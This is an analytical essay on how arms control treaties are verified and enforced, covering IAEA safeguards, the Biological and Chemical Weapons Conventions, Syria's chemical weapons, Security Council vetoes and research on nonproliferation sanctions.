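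In 1993 the agency began a reform, Programme 93+2, to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could take some of the new measures under its existing authority. Others required each state's consent, and for these the agency adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol has to report on much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines, its nuclear fuel cycle research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

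With this information, the agency can sometimes conclude that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, which it calls the "broader conclusion". In 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, and 137 of these also had an Additional Protocol. The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use. The remaining 45 states had no Additional Protocol, so the agency had weaker tools for finding anything they had not declared.

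Even the broader conclusion means only that inspectors found no sign of hidden material after a thorough evaluation, which is weaker than proof that none exists. Ifft recommends that international bodies be more cautious about certifying compliance than about reporting non-compliance, because inspectors may have missed the right site or visited it at the wrong time. But he warns that governments that take this principle to extremes will never settle any compliance dispute.

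### How much material, and how soon

Safeguards deter a government from taking its own plutonium by making early discovery likely, but they cannot physically stop it. The agency therefore needs a standard for how much missing material matters and how soon it must detect the loss.

The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. Critics consider the agency's figures too high, since its figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6. "Conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, which depends on the material's form. Metal is nearly ready to use, while spent reactor fuel needs chemical processing and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

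| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

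NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The table shows that for metal it does not, because a state could finish the parts weeks before inspectors were due to notice the loss. Even where the two match, no time is left for the agency to ask questions, for the Board to meet (normally five times a year) or for anyone to respond. The conversion times assume that the state has already built its workshops, tested its processes and made the bomb's non-nuclear components, so a less prepared state would need longer.

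A delayed finding can help a cheating state as much as poor detection does. After the Director General's first report on Iran in 2003, the Board took more than two years to find the country in non-compliance.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made about 0.2 grams, enriched to around 10 percent on average and 77 percent at most. The agency also learned that the institute had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s and had produced uranium metal without declaring it. South Korea disclosed the laser work while preparing its first declarations under the Additional Protocol, so the new rules helped reveal it. The government maintained that the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

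The agency's glossary defines non-compliance as any violation of a state's obligations under its safeguards agreement, with no minimum amount. By this definition South Korea had clearly not complied. The Director General called the failure to report a matter of serious concern. In November the Board agreed, but it made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the case to the Security Council. The Board's chair cited the small quantities, the lack of any sign that the experiments had continued, and South Korea's cooperation after they were disclosed.

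The quantities were small. One significant quantity of plutonium is more than 11,000 times the amount involved. But the Board had reported earlier cases to the Security Council despite small quantities or a state's cooperation. In 1992 it reported Romania after the new government there disclosed that its communist predecessor had separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium. In March 2004 it reported Libya, which had volunteered to give up its weapons programme. In both cases the Board sent the report for information and did not ask for punishment.

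The contrast looked worse because several governments were then pressing the Board to report Iran. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, later argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that Iran tried to exploit these inconsistencies, and that the agency should clarify the basis on which it reports violations. Critics suspected that the Board had spared South Korea because it was an American ally. But South Korea's violation was also minor, while Iran's undeclared work was far larger and had lasted much longer. Members usually handle minor violations quietly whoever commits them, so the case doesn't show whether the alliance mattered.

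Findlay doubts that a stricter definition would help, because borderline cases would still cause arguments and the Board needs room for diplomacy. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) accepts that treaty bodies need some flexibility, but warns that improvised responses are easier to attack when political tension is high. In the South Korean case, the Board could have been both consistent and flexible by finding non-compliance, as the definition required, and then recommending no penalty, as it did for Romania. Iran would then have found it harder to argue that the rules applied only to the West's opponents.

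### Biological weapons and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Biological Weapons Convention has no binding declarations, no inspectors to check them, and no board to vote on compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972, and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in institutes that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

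In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence agencies suspected that a military laboratory in the city had accidentally released spores into the air. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980, and Soviet officials replied that people had caught the disease by eating meat from infected animals. Anthrax does occur naturally in livestock in the region, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible.

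The consultation failed because Article V obliges members to consult and cooperate but gives them no right to visit a site, examine patients' records or interview witnesses. The Soviet government therefore controlled almost all the evidence. A complaint to the Security Council would not have solved the problem, because the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. The United States continued to accuse the Soviet Union, which continued to blame contaminated meat, and members had no way to settle the question, either under the treaty or outside it.

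The answer came from political change inside the country. A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak, and Russia admitted that it had run an offensive programme. American and Russian researchers could then interview families in the city. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died further along the same line. Russia, Britain and the United States also set up a process in 1992 that allowed visits to some civilian sites, but it stalled before foreign inspectors reached Russia's military laboratories.

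Members later agreed on a procedure for calling a formal consultative meeting of all parties. Cuba used it in 1997 to accuse the United States of spreading a crop pest, and Russia used it in 2022 to make accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting produced an agreed finding. A consultation without the power to investigate cannot establish whether the accused government violated the treaty.

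### Attempts to add verification

Negotiations on a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not increase confidence in compliance. GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), by an international group of arms control specialists, explains that verification was difficult because a government could carry out forbidden work in a space not much larger than a closet, and because companies and defence laboratories feared that inspectors would pass their secrets to competitors or potential attackers.

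Violations are hard to establish partly because the Biological Weapons Convention bans purposes rather than specific organisms. Under this "general purpose criterion", a laboratory may hold a dangerous organism for a permitted purpose, such as making a vaccine, in a quantity that fits the purpose. The ban stays current as biology advances without anyone having to maintain a list of forbidden organisms, but an inspector who finds a flask of anthrax has not necessarily found a violation.

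In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created a working group to strengthen it, and verification returned to the agenda. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a record of the February talks, members clearly agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification. They disagreed about whether to refer to "legally-binding" measures and about what verification should cover. The United States wanted it to focus on the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted it to cover more, and some wanted it to include the promise to cooperate on peaceful biology.

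CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft text by the end of the August session. That figure overstates how close they are to success, because the hardest disputes are in the remaining text, the group works by consensus, and no agreed paragraph counts until members adopt the whole. Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States also held out on several points in August. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds, the convention will have a forum for discussing verification but no inspectors.

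### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest right of inspection in any treaty open to all states. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse, although it may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or switching off computers. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. If the inspectors find something serious, the parties can refer the case to the United Nations.

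By early 2025, nearly 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, no party had requested a challenge inspection. Requesting one is risky for the accuser. The accused may have more than four days between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, which could be enough to remove evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, many people will take this as an acquittal, and the accuser will look reckless or malicious. The accuser may also have to hint at secret intelligence to justify its request, and the accused can retaliate by demanding an inspection in return.

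Governments have used milder methods than challenge inspections, such as private consultations and the special teams that the treaty's inspectorate created for Syria from 2014. Each year without a challenge inspection makes the first one seem more hostile. Revill and colleagues consider several such tools in WMD treaties underused. Similarly, the IAEA has hardly tried to carry out a special inspection since Romania invited one in 1992 and North Korea refused one in 1993.

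The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter cheating, because a potential cheat has to consider that somebody might invoke it. But a government that has watched other members avoid challenge inspections for decades may reasonably conclude that it won't face one.

### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

These treaties differ so much partly because of politics and partly because of the technologies themselves. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, and how much trouble this causes depends in part on two properties that political scientists call distinguishability and integration.

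A technology is distinguishable if outsiders can easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what it looks like, how separate its military and civilian development are, where and how people deploy it, and how quickly a state could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can look identical to one that enriches it for bombs. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

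Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, inspectors who check one thing will see many others, including unrelated weapons and trade secrets. This adds to the transparency–security trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model, because closer inspection then harms the inspected state more.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits with restricted inspections or none |
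| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Modern biotechnology, satellites, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

States can accept intrusive nuclear inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets for the Soviet Union, but they did not object that inspections would endanger their other defences. Biotechnology is harder to inspect because its civilian uses are widespread and a weapons laboratory can look like any other. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only arms control agreement covering a technology with both problems, and it has no verification. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case because only specialised military units handle them, so inspections reveal little about other forces, but the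 civilian chemical industry is enormous and pressed negotiators to protect its secrets.

A technology's military and civilian uses can also become easier to tell apart. When American and Soviet negotiators discussed a missile freeze in 1964, both countries used similar rockets and launch pads for missiles and for space flight, and the United States demanded inspections that the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, many missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known sites. Satellites had improved by then, but monitoring was also easier because missiles and space rockets differed more.

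Satellites became harder to police over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and armies and businesses increasingly depended on satellites for many purposes. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons.

These categories involve judgement. Researchers rate each technology as high or low on properties that vary by degree, and they already know which negotiations succeeded, which could bias their ratings. Bad relations between the American and Soviet governments could also explain some of the failures. But in June 1979 they signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stuck on whether the American Space Shuttle counted as a weapon.

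## The Security Council veto and violators with powerful protectors

When a treaty body finds a serious violation, it can usually do little more than withhold the treaty's benefits. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, list what a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention might lose, including its vote, its freedom to trade in chemicals and its right to demand a challenge inspection, but it cannot lose its membership. Like the punishment in Downs's tariff model, these losses cannot exceed what the treaty is worth to the violator, so a government that gains more from the weapon than from the treaty will accept them. A heavier penalty has to come from outside the treaty, and negotiators have usually looked to the UN Security Council for it.

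### What the Council can order

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, has no compliance provisions, and neither does the 1963 treaty that bans its members from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In the 1970s, according to Dorn and Scott, treaties on the seabed, biological weapons and environmental warfare began to let members complain to the Security Council. The chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties of the 1990s added penalties of their own. Their governing bodies can suspend a member's rights, recommend that other members impose sanctions, and refer grave cases to the United Nations.

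The Security Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as embargoing trade, freezing assets or cutting transport links, and every UN member must carry them out. If it considers these measures inadequate, it can authorise military action. The Council can use these powers even if no treaty has been violated. In January 1992 it declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was itself a threat to international peace and security, so it can also act against a country that has left a treaty or never joined.

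A resolution of this kind needs nine votes out of fifteen, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it. An abstention does not block it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes that recommend a peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. Treaties still rely on the Council because no other body can bind every country, and the permanent members would almost certainly not have agreed to another body that could act against them.

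No member lodged a formal complaint under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention until 2022, when Russia asked the Security Council to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto.

### Syria's accession and the declared stockpile

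On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, an area of suburbs outside Damascus held by opponents of President Bashar al-Assad. The United States threatened air strikes. Syria had never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) recounts that it did so to avoid the strikes, under pressure from Washington and its protector, Russia. It acceded on 14 September. Two weeks later, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to give up its chemical weapons and provided for measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if it failed to comply. But imposing those measures would require another resolution, which Russia could veto.

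Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war, and several countries helped to destroy them. Few disarmament operations have removed so much so quickly from a government still in power. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has verified the destruction of all these chemicals and of Syria's 27 declared production facilities, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

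The declaration was incomplete, though. From 2014 the inspectorate reported 26 problems with it, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might have kept. By May 2026 the inspectorate had resolved seven.

### The attacks and the vetoes

Attacks with chlorine began in 2014. The convention lets members keep chlorine, which has many lawful uses, but bans its use as a weapon. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission that could establish whether an attack had taken place but had no authority to name the attacker. In August 2015 the Council, with Russia's vote, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the United Nations, to identify those responsible.

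The investigators blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks on three towns and the armed group Islamic State for mustard gas attacks. Their most important case was Khan Shaykhun, where sarin killed more than 80 people in April 2017. They did not visit the town because they considered it too dangerous, and Russia used this to attack their work. But their chemical evidence did not depend on a visit. Impurities in the sarin matched those in the ingredients Syria had handed over for destruction, and in October 2017 the investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible.

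In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chlorine attacks in Syria. In April Russia vetoed a resolution that condemned the attack on Khan Shaykhun and demanded Syria's cooperation. On 24 October, two days before the Joint Investigative Mechanism reported on that attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate. It vetoed two more attempts to save the mandate in November, and the investigation closed. Russia had helped to create the mechanism, so it had not objected in principle to naming attackers, but its vetoes came after the investigators had begun to name the Syrian government.

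### The OPCW acts on its own

No country has a veto in the OPCW. At a special conference in June 2018, its members voted by more than the required two-thirds majority to create the Investigation and Identification Team to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia opposed this, arguing that only the Security Council could assign blame. The team covers attacks on which the UN investigation had not reported before it closed.

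In April 2020 the team concluded that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Latamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, and to resolve the problems with its original declaration. According to the OPCW, Syria did none of these things.

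In April 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote and to stand for the Executive Council. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Newsday noted that no member had been punished this way before. The suspension did Syria very little harm. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls it "largely symbolic", though also a political signal. Assad's government kept its hidden weapons and made no serious effort to win its vote back.

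### After the fall of Assad

Opposition forces overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. They learned of more than 100 sites, beyond the 26 Syria had declared, that might have been involved in the chemical programme. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the OPCW could deal with them, and fighting in the region forced its staff out of the country for several weeks in the spring of 2026.

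In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* records that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. The munitions were empty, according to the American statement in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the transcript of a Council meeting in September. But barrels the inspectors had found buried elsewhere contained chemical agents. In June Syria also declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

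Russia's delegate told the Council in June that the OPCW was rushing to assign blame without a proper investigation and had compromised itself long ago. In September Russia accused the OPCW of dragging out the Syrian case for ten years for political reasons. Evidence that comes through a government eager to discredit its predecessor deserves caution, but the inspectors found and counted these weapons themselves, and the finds support their repeated warnings that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

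Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs in August. The OPCW's Director-General said in November that these were the first declared chemical weapons whose destruction in Syria the organization had verified since 2014 (Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Syria then announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, as Shatta (2026) reported on 26 November in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*. The search continues, and in early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that it believes Syria used to make or deliver chemical weapons.

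The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, with 67 countries sponsoring the decision, according to the German broadcaster DW. Under the 2021 decision, Syria was supposed to complete all the required measures first, and the OPCW reported in May 2026 that it had completed none. But in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the members had allowed the Council to restore the rights on the basis of progress, and added that this set no precedent. Restoring the rights was sensible, because the penalty was aimed at a government that no longer existed. Still, a future violator could point out that members once waived the conditions they had set.

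The vetoes ended the UN investigation in Syria and ruled out sanctions that every country would have had to apply. But those sanctions might not have changed Assad's mind. He was fighting for survival, and the attacks had continued despite heavy American and European sanctions. Like most of the cases Roberts reviewed in 2001, Syria moved towards compliance only after a change of regime.

### Hughes's comparison of three treaties

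Robert Hughes, who works on treaty verification at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, asked in 2022 what decides how states respond to violations. Hughes compared past cases under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT, including Sverdlovsk, Syria, Iraq's nuclear programme and South Korea's experiments. Hughes sorted the responses using three models. Two are the managerial model and a transformational one, which draws states into a loose agreement in the hope that taking part will change what they want. Hughes added the third, a "punitivist" model that relies on penalties.

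Hughes found that members followed the treaty's enforcement steps when a violation was large, but consulted and cooperated when it was small, regardless of the treaty's text. The identity of the violator mattered in every case, and Hughes concluded that the Security Council's permanent members and their allies are "fundamentally impervious to punitive measures".

The finding about scale fits the South Korean case, where the IAEA's Board declined to report less than a gram of plutonium to the Security Council. It fits the Soviet biological weapons programme less well. The United States consulted Moscow about Sverdlovsk, but no state took the next step and complained to the Council. Either the steps for large violations are optional, or the Soviet veto made a complaint pointless.

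There are also too few cases to show whether the response depends on the scale of the violation or on who committed it. When the Council acted against Iraq in 1991, Iraq had a large programme, no protector and a recent military defeat, and any of these might explain the harsh response. The chemical weapons ban provides a clearer test of the second finding because two permanent members have faced complaints under it.

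### Late destruction by the United States and Russia

The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy their chemical weapons by April 2007, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Both missed the final deadline. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years late.

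Missing the deadline was a plain breach of a central obligation, but the members imposed no penalty and made no finding of non-compliance. In December 2011 they decided, with only Iran voting against, that the late countries should finish as soon as possible, submit plans and regular reports, and receive visits from other members.

This appears to fit Hughes's second finding, but the missed deadlines are weak evidence that permanent members get special treatment. The same decision covered Libya, which was also late and had neither a veto nor much influence. All three countries had declared the stocks in question and were destroying them under inspection, so the delay gave them little military advantage. The American delay came largely from cost, environmental rules and local opposition to incinerators. Chayes and Chayes would have recommended much the same response for any country in this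 position.

### Allegations against Russia in Ukraine

Russia's conduct in Ukraine is a harder case because Russia is accused of using chemical weapons deliberately. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches. Police may use tear gas, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russian use of these chemicals had become widespread.

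The OPCW has confirmed part of this. At Ukraine's request, its experts examined samples from the front and found CS, a common tear gas, as they reported in 2024 and 2025. They had no mandate to say who had used it. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine. In late November 2026, Russia was discussing a visit by OPCW experts to investigate its accusations, according to *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik.

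Russia has faced some consequences within the organisation. It used to hold a seat on the Executive Council as a matter of course, but on 24 November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win one. It received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, the Ukrainian agency UNN reported in *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Russia could still stand for election, so the members had not suspended its rights as they had Syria's, perhaps partly because the evidence against Russia is weaker. Nobody has accused it of an attack on the scale of Ghouta, and no international team has publicly traced the chemicals in Ukraine to Russian forces as investigators traced the sarin in Syria.

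Hughes's second finding is therefore right about the Security Council, where Russia can veto any penalty, but too strong if it covers every kind of penalty. Britain, for example, sanctioned Russia's chemical defence troops in October 2024 over the alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine. The privilege also extends beyond chemical weapons. When Russia deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned, the United States responded by leaving the treaty.

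### Mian's case against the United States

In *The American Problem*, the physicist Zia Mian (2003) argues that we should judge compliance machinery by how well it works against the most powerful state. Most writing on enforcement treats the United States as an enforcer. Mian's essay opens with a story about a pirate who asks Alexander the Great why a man with one small ship is a thief while a man with a navy is an emperor.

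Mian's charges include the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, the rejection of the draft inspection protocol for biological weapons, and the nuclear powers' failure to disarm under the NPT. Mian also argues that Washington's response to the spread of nuclear weapons depends more on American interests in a country than on what that country has done. The paper compares Washington's treatment of Israel, India and Pakistan with that of Iraq and North Korea, and calls this an "American standard" rather than a double standard.

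Much of this has a good legal answer. The ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal after notice, and rejecting a draft protocol breaks no promise. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, while Iraq and North Korea did, so there is a legal reason to treat the two groups differently. The NPT obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith but sets no date, and the United States has cut its stockpile by more than 85 percent since the 1960s. Many of Mian's complaints are about whether the rules are fair, not whether states comply with them.

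This reply does not answer one charge. The United States attached conditions to its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including a right to refuse inspections of American facilities. Mian quotes John Gee, then deputy head of the OPCW, who said the conditions appeared "prima facie" contrary to the convention. The convention gives members no such right, and a smaller country that claimed one would look as if it had something to hide. Mian's test is also useful, although it does not single out the United States, since no treaty body can force an inspection on Russia or China either.

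### Ways round the veto

The OPCW's handling of Syria is the best example of what majority voting can do. Its members created an investigation after the Council had closed one, and they punished a government that the Council could not. But they could take away only the rights that come with membership, and they can only recommend sanctions to each other, not order them.

Majority voting also has a political drawback. In November 2025 a senior Chinese diplomat complained that OPCW members were dividing the organisation by increasingly calling votes instead of seeking consensus (China Daily, 2025). China had opposed the suspension of Syria, so the complaint is partly self-interested. But the United States once had similar worries. During the negotiations on the convention, it insisted that members should not vote on whether a country was complying, according to Dorn and Scott. Governments tend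 to favour these votes when they expect to win them. A body that votes often may lose the cooperation of the states it outvotes, which inspectors need to enter their territory.

The UN General Assembly has no veto. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, it can recommend, but not require, collective measures, including the use of force, when a veto prevents the Council from acting. Since 2022 it has also held a debate after every veto. Its most practical contribution on Syria was to create a body in December 2016 to collect evidence for prosecutions. The OPCW passes information to this body. Prosecutions can take years, but they threaten individual officials, whom trade sanctions may hardly affect. Syria's representative told the Council in September 2026 that the country was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons.

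Negotiators can also design a penalty that takes effect unless the Council votes to stop it, so that a veto keeps the penalty in place. Under the snapback procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, old UN sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. But the Council has to approve such a procedure in advance, while the future violator's protectors still support the deal.

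The remaining option is for coalitions of willing states to act without a Council vote. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it, and more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian officials. Coalitions have also used force. The United States bombed a Syrian air base after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and in April 2018 it struck chemical weapons sites with Britain and France after an attack on the town of Douma. Most international lawyers consider such strikes illegal without the Council's approval. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer afterwards, but by then Assad's forces had retaken the suburbs of Damascus and had less reason to use the weapons.

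Coalitions cannot easily isolate a country whose protector keeps supplying it with money and arms. Changing what the protector wants may be more effective. When the United States threatened Syria with air strikes in 2013, Russia pressed Assad to give up his chemical weapons rather than ignore the threat, probably because it expected the strikes to do him more harm than losing the weapons. After Russian aircraft joined the war on Assad's side in September 2015, a finding against his air force also embarrassed Moscow.

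## Sanctions, inducements and the right to withdraw: Libya and North Korea

Governments that want to punish a treaty violator without going to war usually turn to economic sanctions. When a veto blocks the Security Council, the United States can still impose its own. *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (Davenport, 2025) reviews a book of the same name in which one contributor distinguishes four aims. Sanctions can register disapproval, deter a future act, constrain a government by denying it money and parts, or coerce it into changing course. Sanctions that fail to coerce may still be useful, because blocking a shipment of centrifuge parts slows a weapons programme even if the country's leader remains determined to pursue it.

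Deterring a weapons programme should be easier than reversing one, because a government that has not started gives up only the prospect of a bomb. A government halfway to a bomb has already spent much of the money and effort required, employs scientists and generals whose careers depend on continuing, and will look weak if it stops under pressure. In most cases it also went ahead knowing that sanctions might follow.

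The political scientist Nicholas Miller sets out three conditions for deterrence in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). The government must believe the threat, the sanctions must cost it more than the bomb is worth, and it must expect to escape them by holding back. Suppose a bomb is worth B to the government and sanctions would cost it C. Let p be the chance of sanctions if it builds the bomb, and r the chance of sanctions if it does not. The threat then deters when

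(p − r)C > B

With C = 10, p = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the threat of sanctions is enough to deter a government that values the bomb at less than 7. If the government comes to expect a 50% chance of sanctions even if it holds back, r rises to 0.5 and the threshold drops to 3, although the penalty for building a bomb is as harsh and as likely as before. A government already under sanctions likewise has little reason to stop its weapons program unless stopping brings relief.

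### Why successful threats are hard to see

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that since the late 1970s sanctions had not halted nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of sanctions had deterred other countries from starting them. The study combined a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

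Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that required the president to cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards, which made the threat of sanctions credible from then on. The threat had most effect on countries that depended on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after.

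Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, extended the argument, and Saunders, Coe and colleagues discussed it in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019). Once a nuclear programme had started, sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases. Miller attributes the low success rate to a selection effect, in which the governments most afraid of sanctions never start a programme, so those that end up under sanctions are the least likely to give in.

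An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose ten governments value a bomb at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and any government that starts a programme faces sanctions whose harm is 6.5 on the same scale. If all ten governments know this, the first six never start. The other four start, suffer the sanctions and carry on. Anyone who studies only the sanctions that were imposed counts four attempts and no successes, although the threat prevented six programmes. Now suppose the governments wrongly expect the harm to be only 3.5. Three hold back and seven start, but three of the seven give up when they discover that the harm is 6.5. Sanctions now seem to work in three cases out of seven, although the same four programmes remain as before.

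Sanctions that governments actually impose should therefore work mainly when they surprise the target. South Korea and Taiwan fit this pattern, because both started their nuclear weapons programs before Congress passed its sanctions laws, and both depended heavily on American protection. South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976, after Washington warned that the deal would endanger their whole relationship. Taiwan gave way in stages and closed its main research reactor in 1988. Nooruddin similarly found, across sanctions of all kinds, that the unmeasured factors that lead governments to impose sanctions also make those sanctions less likely to succeed.

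The reviewers mostly accepted Miller's argument but pointed to other changes in the same years. The NPT entered into force in 1970, and Matthew Fuhrmann suspected that the treaty caused some of the effect Miller credits to American law. (Miller's result holds whether or not the analysis controls for treaty membership, but the treaty may also have influenced countries that had not joined.) Julia Macdonald noted that the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s. Bell et al. (2023) list sanctions as one of many American tools, along with leverage over other countries' civilian nuclear industries and cooperation with the Soviet Union.

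Another problem is that Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops stationed in a country, and a country that hosts them has less need of its own bomb. But American troops were protecting allies long before 1976, so protection alone would not explain why dependence began to matter more after that date. This timing is the best evidence for Miller's account, though it does not show how much of the effect came from sanctions and how much from the export controls introduced with them.

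### Later tests and the case for inducements

In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics (2021) examined what countries with weapons programmes did with their enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1945 and 2012. After a year under nuclear sanctions, they cut back these plants 6.25 percent of the time, compared with 9.13 percent after a year without sanctions. They expanded the plants 16.35 percent of the time after a year under sanctions, compared with 14.37 percent after a year without. Petrovics concluded that nuclear sanctions may be worse than doing nothing.

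The evidence does not support so strong a claim. The first figure represents 13 cases out of 208, and once Petrovics controlled for other policies and the time period, nuclear sanctions had no statistically significant effect in either direction. The list of weapons programmes also includes those of the United States and Britain, whose reasons for opening or closing a plant had little to do with foreign pressure. Because every country in the analysis had already started a programme, the analysis cannot test whether the threat of sanctions deters others from starting one. Its results are compatible with Miller's.

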